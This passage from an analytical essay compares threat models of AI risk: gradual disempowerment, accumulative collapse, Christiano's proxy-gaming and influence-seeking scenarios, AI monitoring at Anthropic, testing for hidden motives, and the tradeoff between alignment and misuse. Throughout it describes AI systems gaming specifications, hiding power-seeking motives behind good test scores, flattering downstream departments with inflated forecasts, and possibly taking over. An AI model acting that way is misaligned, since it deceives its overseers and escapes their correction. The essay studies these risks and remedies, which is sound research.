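Davidson considers gradual disempowerment a useful lens on misalignment and power concentration, not an important risk of its own kind. This follows from his dilemma, in which the convincing versions of the story turn into one of those two risks. But when he builds the strongest case for the other side, he says the account could be new and interesting without working under *perfect* alignment, as long as it worked once developers could prevent unwanted power-seeking. This standard is fairer than the remedy test, because nobody expects the first widely used AI systems to be perfectly aligned.

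### Sorting by the path to disaster

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts accounts by how the disaster unfolds. In the *decisive* hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events, usually brought about by a superintelligent AI, cause extinction or permanently cripple humanity's potential. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

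These disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually treat such harms as social or ethical risks, separate from existential ones. Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the two sets of concerns are connected, because enough social harm can turn into an existential risk.

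For example, suppose a country's hospitals keep 40% of their beds free for emergencies, but cyberattacks, failed software and staff cuts reduce that share by three percentage points each year. In year five, when 25% of beds are free, the hospitals can handle an epidemic that needs 15%. In year nine, when only 13% are free, they can't. The epidemic is no worse in year nine, so people who look only at the epidemic will miss the small yearly losses that left the hospitals unable to cope.

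Gradual disempowerment also builds up slowly, but it doesn't need a trigger like the epidemic. The hospitals could stay open, well equipped and ready for emergencies while fewer and fewer people had any say in how they were run. "Gradual Disempowerment" cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, but that hypothesis describes collapsing resilience rather than institutions that work well for purposes other than people's. Strengthening the hospitals would help prevent a collapse but do little to give people a say in how they were run.

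Part II of *What failure looks like*, by contrast, fits the accumulative pattern well. Society slowly becomes so dependent on automated systems that it could not recover from a correlated failure, and then a war or natural disaster triggers one. But Part II also involves influence-seeking AI, which people usually associate with the decisive hypothesis, so Kasirzadeh's distinction can't settle whether an account involves misalignment. Misaligned systems, criminals using obedient systems, or both might weaken a society.

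The word "decisive" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that an event looks dramatic or that it settles the future. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and calls it "the point where we failed". A slow loss of influence could have such a point without any dramatic event. It might be a routine vote to automate the last human-run part of an army, which people recognise as the point of no return only years later. People would experience the loss as gradual, but it would still be decisive in Ord's sense.

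### Where published taxonomies would place the 2025 accounts

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, classified existing threat models by their technical cause and their path to catastrophe. One technical cause is *specification gaming*, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. The other is *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere. The path to catastrophe is either a misaligned power-seeking system or the interaction of many systems.

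Part I would fit under specification gaming and the interaction of many systems. Part II leads to power-seeking, and its most natural cause is goal misgeneralisation, since the systems end up with goals that their good scores conceal. The production web also involves many interacting systems, and its cause is specification gaming if the companies pursue poorly chosen measures of productivity.

The version of gradual disempowerment in which AIs do as they are told fits only half of this scheme, because it has a path, the interaction of many systems, but no technical cause. A company's AI that sells addictive products on its owner's instructions isn't gaming a specification, since it isn't exploiting a gap between what the owner said and what he meant. One could also apply the term to an economy that rewards such products, with profit as the faulty objective, but that would be a stretch.

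The omission follows from the scope of DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review*, which covers only ways misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. The review also judges each model by how well it helps people choose between alignment research projects, and warns readers not to treat those judgements as overall verdicts. Its scheme can show that the 2025 account doesn't start from a known technical fault, but not that the account is less likely or less important.

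*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, written during an internship at the French organisation EffiSciences, criticises the DeepMind scheme for describing the technical causes of some threat models inaccurately. Correcting those descriptions would still not let the scheme classify an account that has no technical cause.

A later, broader DeepMind scheme (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk of severe harm from artificial general intelligence into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Researchers generally use "structural" for harms that come from incentives and interactions, with no one person or system to blame, and gradual disempowerment by obedient AI fits. Power concentration counts as misuse when an owner uses AI to seize power, and as part of a structural problem when owners grow dominant through ordinary markets.

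### Whether it is a threat model at all

Some critics are more concerned about whether the later accounts are threat models. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, but gave the paper some credit for its use of oil states. Davidson wanted examples of harmful things that institutions would have strong incentives to do, such as stopping food production, and an estimate of how strong those incentives would be.

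A threat model should be precise enough to show what would prevent the harm. The 2025 paper partly does this. It implies that people are safe as long as institutions either need them or have to obey them, so a measure that preserves one of these conditions should help. But it doesn't say how much institutions must need or obey people to keep them safe. It is also more precise about why people might lose their protection than about what would follow in a particular country or industry.

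### What each label costs

Calling the 2025 accounts misalignment keeps the attention of researchers who already worry about AI, and rightly suggests that the result could be as bad as a takeover. However, people may then assume that better training would solve the problem. The definition is also very broad. Kulveit and his co-authors mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes to protect its profits. That industry was misaligned with the public by their definition, so readers can't infer from the label that AI was involved or that an AI system was faulty.

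Excluding the later accounts from misalignment threat models keeps the meaning of "misaligned" clear, and makes it harder to declare the future safe just because AI systems do as they are told. But it can also lead alignment researchers to treat the problem as someone else's. Krakovna and colleagues name structural risks and then concentrate on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment. That division of labour is reasonable only if other people work on the structural risks.

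Leaving the later accounts out does the most harm in cases that combine a mild fault with a bad incentive. Davidson finds it an interesting possibility that competition could disempower people through AI systems that are misaligned but don't seek power. Suppose ten AI-run departments pass a sales forecast along a chain, and each inflates it by 3% to please the next. The final forecast is about 34% too high. A safety team that tests one department for dangerous behaviour could reasonably pass it, and an economist who studies automation might accept the forecast as accurate. If the company's rivals inflate their forecasts too, a manager who insists on honest figures will look worse than her competitors.

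## What research and policy each account calls for

A company whose AI-run departments inflate their sales forecasts has several possible remedies, but each addresses a different problem and may do little about the others. The company could counter proxy optimisation by training the systems on how accurate their forecasts turn out to be, instead of on how much they please the next department. It could counter influence-seeking by checking whether any system exaggerates for a purpose of its own. It could counter drift by agreeing with its rivals to let outsiders audit everyone's forecasts, so that an honest manager no longer looks worse than her competitors.

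### Better signals for training

Part I of *What failure looks like* blames the gap between what people can measure and what they want, so its research agenda starts with what developers reward. One option is to ask for people's judgement later. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model that gives advice about disputes at work:

| Version | Users who approve the same day | Users who still approve three months later |
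|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 65% |

A gets higher same-day ratings, although B's advice holds up better. *Who's in Charge?* gives a reason to expect such cases, since users gave above-average ratings to conversations that put their judgement at risk. Waiting ten years for a rating is impractical, and a user whom the AI has misled may still be satisfied after three months.

Evaluators therefore also need help. A second AI system could look for flaws in the first one's work and be rewarded only when people can confirm them. The pension trustees in the earlier example couldn't value private companies, but they could understand a report that a similar company had just sold for half the value listed in their accounts. This works as long as checking a flaw is much easier than finding it, which Christiano expects will no longer be true in the most complicated areas.

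The mathematics of proxies suggests a policy of putting expiry dates on the targets given to AI systems, so that people can correct them regularly. For example, a city could let an AI system pursue a crime target for six months, then renew the target only if a survey of victims, run without the system's involvement, showed that policing had improved. Repeated correction helps only if the AI doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

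### Looking for motives that scores can't reveal

In Part II, an influence-seeking system can score as well as an honest one, so researchers need evidence that the system can't anticipate. They could examine the model's internal computations or set tests that look just like ordinary work.

If developers retrain a model whenever it fails a test, they may simply select for models that pass. They could use two tests during training and keep a third for deciding whether to deploy the model. If a model passed the first two but failed the third, that would show that training had hidden the problem. But the third test would lose its value if developers kept retraining until the model passed it too.

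Monitoring is a further check after deployment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how well they oversee their own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000.

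A second system reviews the agents' records afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. If both figures describe the same step, people see at most about one transcript in a million through this review. That may be enough if the automated reviewers are reliable, but Christiano worried about this arrangement, in which AI systems do nearly all the inspecting of other AI systems. The low blocking rate is as ambiguous as the 99% approval rate at the benefits office.

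Part II also calls for limits on deployment, because the catastrophe it describes depends on society being unable to recover when many AI systems fail together. Governments could stop any single model from running most of a country's hospitals and make electricity companies practise working without AI for a day each year. These precautions would help even if nobody found a way to detect hidden motives.

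### Measuring how much influence people have

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes four kinds of response to drift: measuring human influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening human influence, and aligning whole systems. Measurement is hard because there is no outside standard for how well an economy or a culture serves people.

One proposal is to track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Suppose a law firm replaces junior lawyers who cost $4 million a year with an AI system that costs $1 million, and its fees stay the same. Official statistics would show lower wages and higher profits, with no entry for AI. To add one, statisticians would have to choose between counting what the firm pays for AI ($1 million) and what it used to pay for the same work ($4 million), then use that method consistently.

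Neither figure shows who makes the firm's decisions, so Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content AI creates and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in lobbying and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. RAND would add how much time people have to decide and whether an AI system's authority covers one task or many.

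Existing statistics mostly measure adoption. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can describe AI's economic role. It cites Eurostat figures showing that the share of EU companies using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. In those figures, a company that uses AI to tidy up its emails counts the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers.

An indicator also has to distinguish useful help from lost influence, and Kulveit and colleagues list how to do this as an open question. *Who's in Charge?* offers part of an answer. Losing a skill matters if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered.

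*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* sets four conditions for measuring the power that one person loses to an AI advisor. The measure must use her actual goals, not an average over goals she might have had. It must track her ability to change outcomes, so a pensioner doesn't gain power just because the stock market rises. It must assign the advisor no power if its messages make no difference, and the same power as a direct agent if she always obeys. It must also give the loss as a single number, the gap between what she could have attained at the start and what is actually attained. The conditions are sensible, but researchers can't observe what she would have attained with different advice, so they would have to estimate it from comparable people.

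### An index of AI work, and attempts to check it

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is one of the few indicators of this kind with published results. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. No measured area had reached AL5.

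This is a large change in six months, but the number is uncertain. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI work carries risks. The index also can't measure how effective the supervision at AL4 is. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. If managers respond by giving reviewers less time for each change, people could lose control without any change in the index.

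Outside evaluators have had mixed success in checking Anthropic's claims. In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated research section of a company risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey whose questions were not detailed enough. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

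METR had much better access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for anyone who wants AI progress to slow down. But the removals mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, much of which METR says has several plausible interpretations.

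Anthropic's Economic Index covers a much wider range of jobs. It estimates how much of each occupation Claude can perform, weighting tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them. The share is large for data entry workers. These estimates help show who might lose bargaining power, but not whether they have lost it. Mitchell says more generally in the CBS News article that measurement isn't enough unless someone acts on it.

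### Limits, taxes and stronger institutions

Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. They also suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, with the money going to citizens and to subsidies for human work in important sectors. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps because of the competition discussed earlier, though stopgaps could still allow time to find something better.

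The tax proposal conflicts with their warning that a government funded by AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, because a successful tax on AI revenue would create such a government. Subsidies for human work might avoid some of this problem, but a subsidised job gives a worker leverage only if someone needs the work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* says that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early makes the tax more likely to pass, but a later government could keep the tax and stop sharing the money.

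Mitchell's version of human oversight is "strategic friction", deliberately keeping people involved at fixed steps so that they notice problems they would otherwise miss. For example, a hospital might require doctors to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This would catch errors and preserve the doctors' skills, but it would take time that a rival hospital might save by skipping this step.

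To strengthen human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. They also suggest *conditional prediction markets*, where people bet on what would follow from a decision. In one market, people might bet on what youth unemployment will be if parliament passes a law, and in another, on what it will be if parliament doesn't. The organisers cancel the bets on whichever option parliament rejects. The difference between the two predictions gives voters a warning, provided nobody with a stake in the law has distorted the prices.

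Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the starting point of disempowerment, since people use the values they get from it to govern the economy and the state. If so, regulators should start with recommendation algorithms and AI companions. But in the earlier tax example, the harm starts with wages and spreads to politics without any change in what people value, so culture is probably not the only starting point.

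The last category, aligning whole systems, is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to preserve human values in a society of many interacting people and AI systems. They admit that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like. Later work on aligning institutions has mostly added untested proposals. In *The Intelligence Curse*, for example, Drago and Laine want to connect institutions more closely to the people they serve. They doubt this would be stable alone, because those in power may lose interest in ordinary people before the reforms are finished, so they also want to spread decentralised technology that keeps people economically useful for as long as possible.

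### Greenblatt's ranking

Greenblatt disagrees with that last priority. In a 2025 post that took him about an hour and a half, Greenblatt ranked the interventions he thought most useful against the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment:

1. *Mandatory interoperability.* This is the rule mentioned earlier that would let outside firms customise AI companies' models. The companies would either give those firms deep access or hand the models to secure third parties. He compares this to rules that make telecoms companies open their networks to competitors.
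2. *AI advisors and representatives* aligned with individual people, whose prospects depend on the questions of trust and leverage discussed earlier.
3. *Public awareness*, through transparency, demonstrations of what AI can do, and frequent releases of new models, so that people bargain while they still have power.

He gives lower priority to making people with AI more competitive, because the economy already has huge incentives to do this and because it might speed up AI development. He thinks redistribution and preserving democracy are good aims, but that working on them now would achieve less. He would leave most of the research on how to align civilisation for future AI advisors to do.

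One commenter objected that the plan would come either too early or too late. While AI still depends on its user's skill, the commenter argued, companies and governments with expert staff will use it better than ordinary people can, and by the time skill no longer matters, ordinary people will have lost their economic value. The commenter also expected governments to take over any system that distributed loyal AI, perhaps by requiring each model to put the law above other instructions and then rewriting the law. Another commenter replied that "the powers that be" are not a single group, and that rival factions with their own AI systems might protect such a scheme from each other. That seems right for countries with real political competition, but less so for a one-party state.

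A further objection is that AI companies draw power from their profits and from keeping their best models to themselves, and customisation doesn't directly change either. More competition among firms that adapt the models could reduce those profits, and frequent releases could narrow the gap between public and private models.

Laine liked the interoperability proposal but thought Greenblatt underrated technology that helps people work with AI. He thinks the direction of technical progress depends heavily on culture and on particular people, so builders can change it. He also thinks governments are more likely to adopt new ways of coordinating if others have already tried them at scale. Another participant doubted that AI development could change course so easily, estimating that full automation offers more than 99% of the value. If that is roughly right, technology that keeps people useful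 will need protection from competition as well as good design.

### Where the agendas agree

Monitoring and transparency help against all three mechanisms. Records of what AI systems did can show that a proxy has failed, that a system is gathering access it doesn't need, or that staff have stopped making decisions. A company can catch an influence-seeker with private monitoring, but citizens who are losing influence to that company need to see the results themselves.

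Slower deployment also helps in each case, because it gives people time to revise their measures, test for hidden motives and adapt their institutions. The training pauses of 2026 were too short for people to do much of this. Anthropic has called for a way to slow or pause development across several companies and countries that lets each verify what the others are doing. It argues that a pause by one company would only change who leads.

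Greenblatt's wish for frequent releases can be compatible with slower development. A developer could slow the training of more powerful models while promptly releasing those it already uses internally. If it slowed only public releases, it would have more time for testing, but the gap between its own AI and everyone else's would grow.

### The alignment tradeoff

The agendas conflict most over obedience. An AI army that always follows orders can't revolt on its own, but it would also never refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

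Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe this as a tradeoff. A highly capable misaligned AI might disempower humanity because power would help it achieve its goals. An aligned one would serve whoever controls it, and they doubt that anyone could be trusted with so much power. A would-be dictator needs an AI that is at least partly aligned, because he can't carry out his plans with a system that doesn't reliably follow them.

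Suppose that alignment work cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 2% but raises the chance that a few people seize power from 1% to 6%. Assuming the two outcomes can't both happen, the total risk falls from 11% to 8%, so the work is worthwhile. If the chance that a few people seize power rose to 12% instead, the total would rise to 14%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the success of alignment research depends partly on who will own the systems.

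Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid increasing misuse, although many current techniques plausibly do increase it. They recommend more robust AI systems, control methods, which aim to limit the damage a misaligned AI can do, and above all good governance. Governance matters partly because control methods also give more power to whoever operates them.

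Critics argue that an AI may gain little from extreme power compared with a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power is useful for *open-ended* goals, which have no limits in time or space, such as "maximise pleasure" as opposed to "have fun tonight". This suggests that developers might reduce the risk of takeover by keeping AI goals limited, without making the systems more useful to a dictator. However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect strong commercial incentives to build systems with open-ended goals.

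An AI could also refuse clearly illegal orders, which would preserve some of the protection that human soldiers and officials now provide. People would have to decide which orders are clearly illegal and make sure that the AI didn't also refuse legitimate correction. In the 2025 account, the laws themselves can also change. An AI that obeys the law would help a parliament resist a coup, but it wouldn't stop parliament from slowly reducing what citizens can decide.

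### What the law covers in late 2026

Most of the new rules concern the companies that develop AI:

| Measure | What it does | Mechanism it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | The European Commission can demand information, test models and fine developers | Influence-seeking, and proxy optimisation where tests reveal it |
| US state transparency and audit laws | Developers describe their safety practices, and auditors check them where the law requires it | Influence-seeking and proxy optimisation |
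| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Influence-seeking and proxy optimisation |
| California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone | A person has to take part in the decision | Drift, at a single step |

The EU's powers are the strongest of these against a misaligned model, because the Commission doesn't have to rely on what a developer chooses to publish. The AI Act also has rules on human oversight of high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs and benefits. These rules would do more against drift, but they don't yet apply.

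State laws work mainly by exposing what companies do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the recent laws that require companies to publish their safety practices, but says transparency alone is no longer enough. An audit is more useful than a company's own description, as METR's review of the staff survey showed, but only if the auditor can see the evidence and report what it found.

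The White House accord is weaker because it is voluntary, so a company that decides its promises have become too expensive can abandon them without breaking the law. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in mid-September 2026 President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. The Associated Press reported that he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the accord about two weeks later.

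California's ban protects workers from losing their jobs because of an AI mistake that nobody checked. But a manager could comply by approving the AI's recommendation after a quick look, as the benefits office staff did. As long as a person makes the decision, a company could also still close its call centre and use AI instead, and the workers would lose their leverage.

These measures therefore leave one mechanism, drift, mostly unaddressed. None of them requires governments or companies to publish how many decisions they have handed to AI, limits how much a state can depend on AI profits, or gives citizens a secure claim to a share of those profits. Some of this is under discussion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists tax policy and the balance of power between state and society among the areas that need new thinking, and the company has published a policy framework on job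 displacement.

Older laws offer more protection against drift than any of the new ones, because they still let people vote, strike, form parties and take their government to court. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments and companies will have less reason to respond when people use these rights, and that governments will have less to lose by rolling them back.
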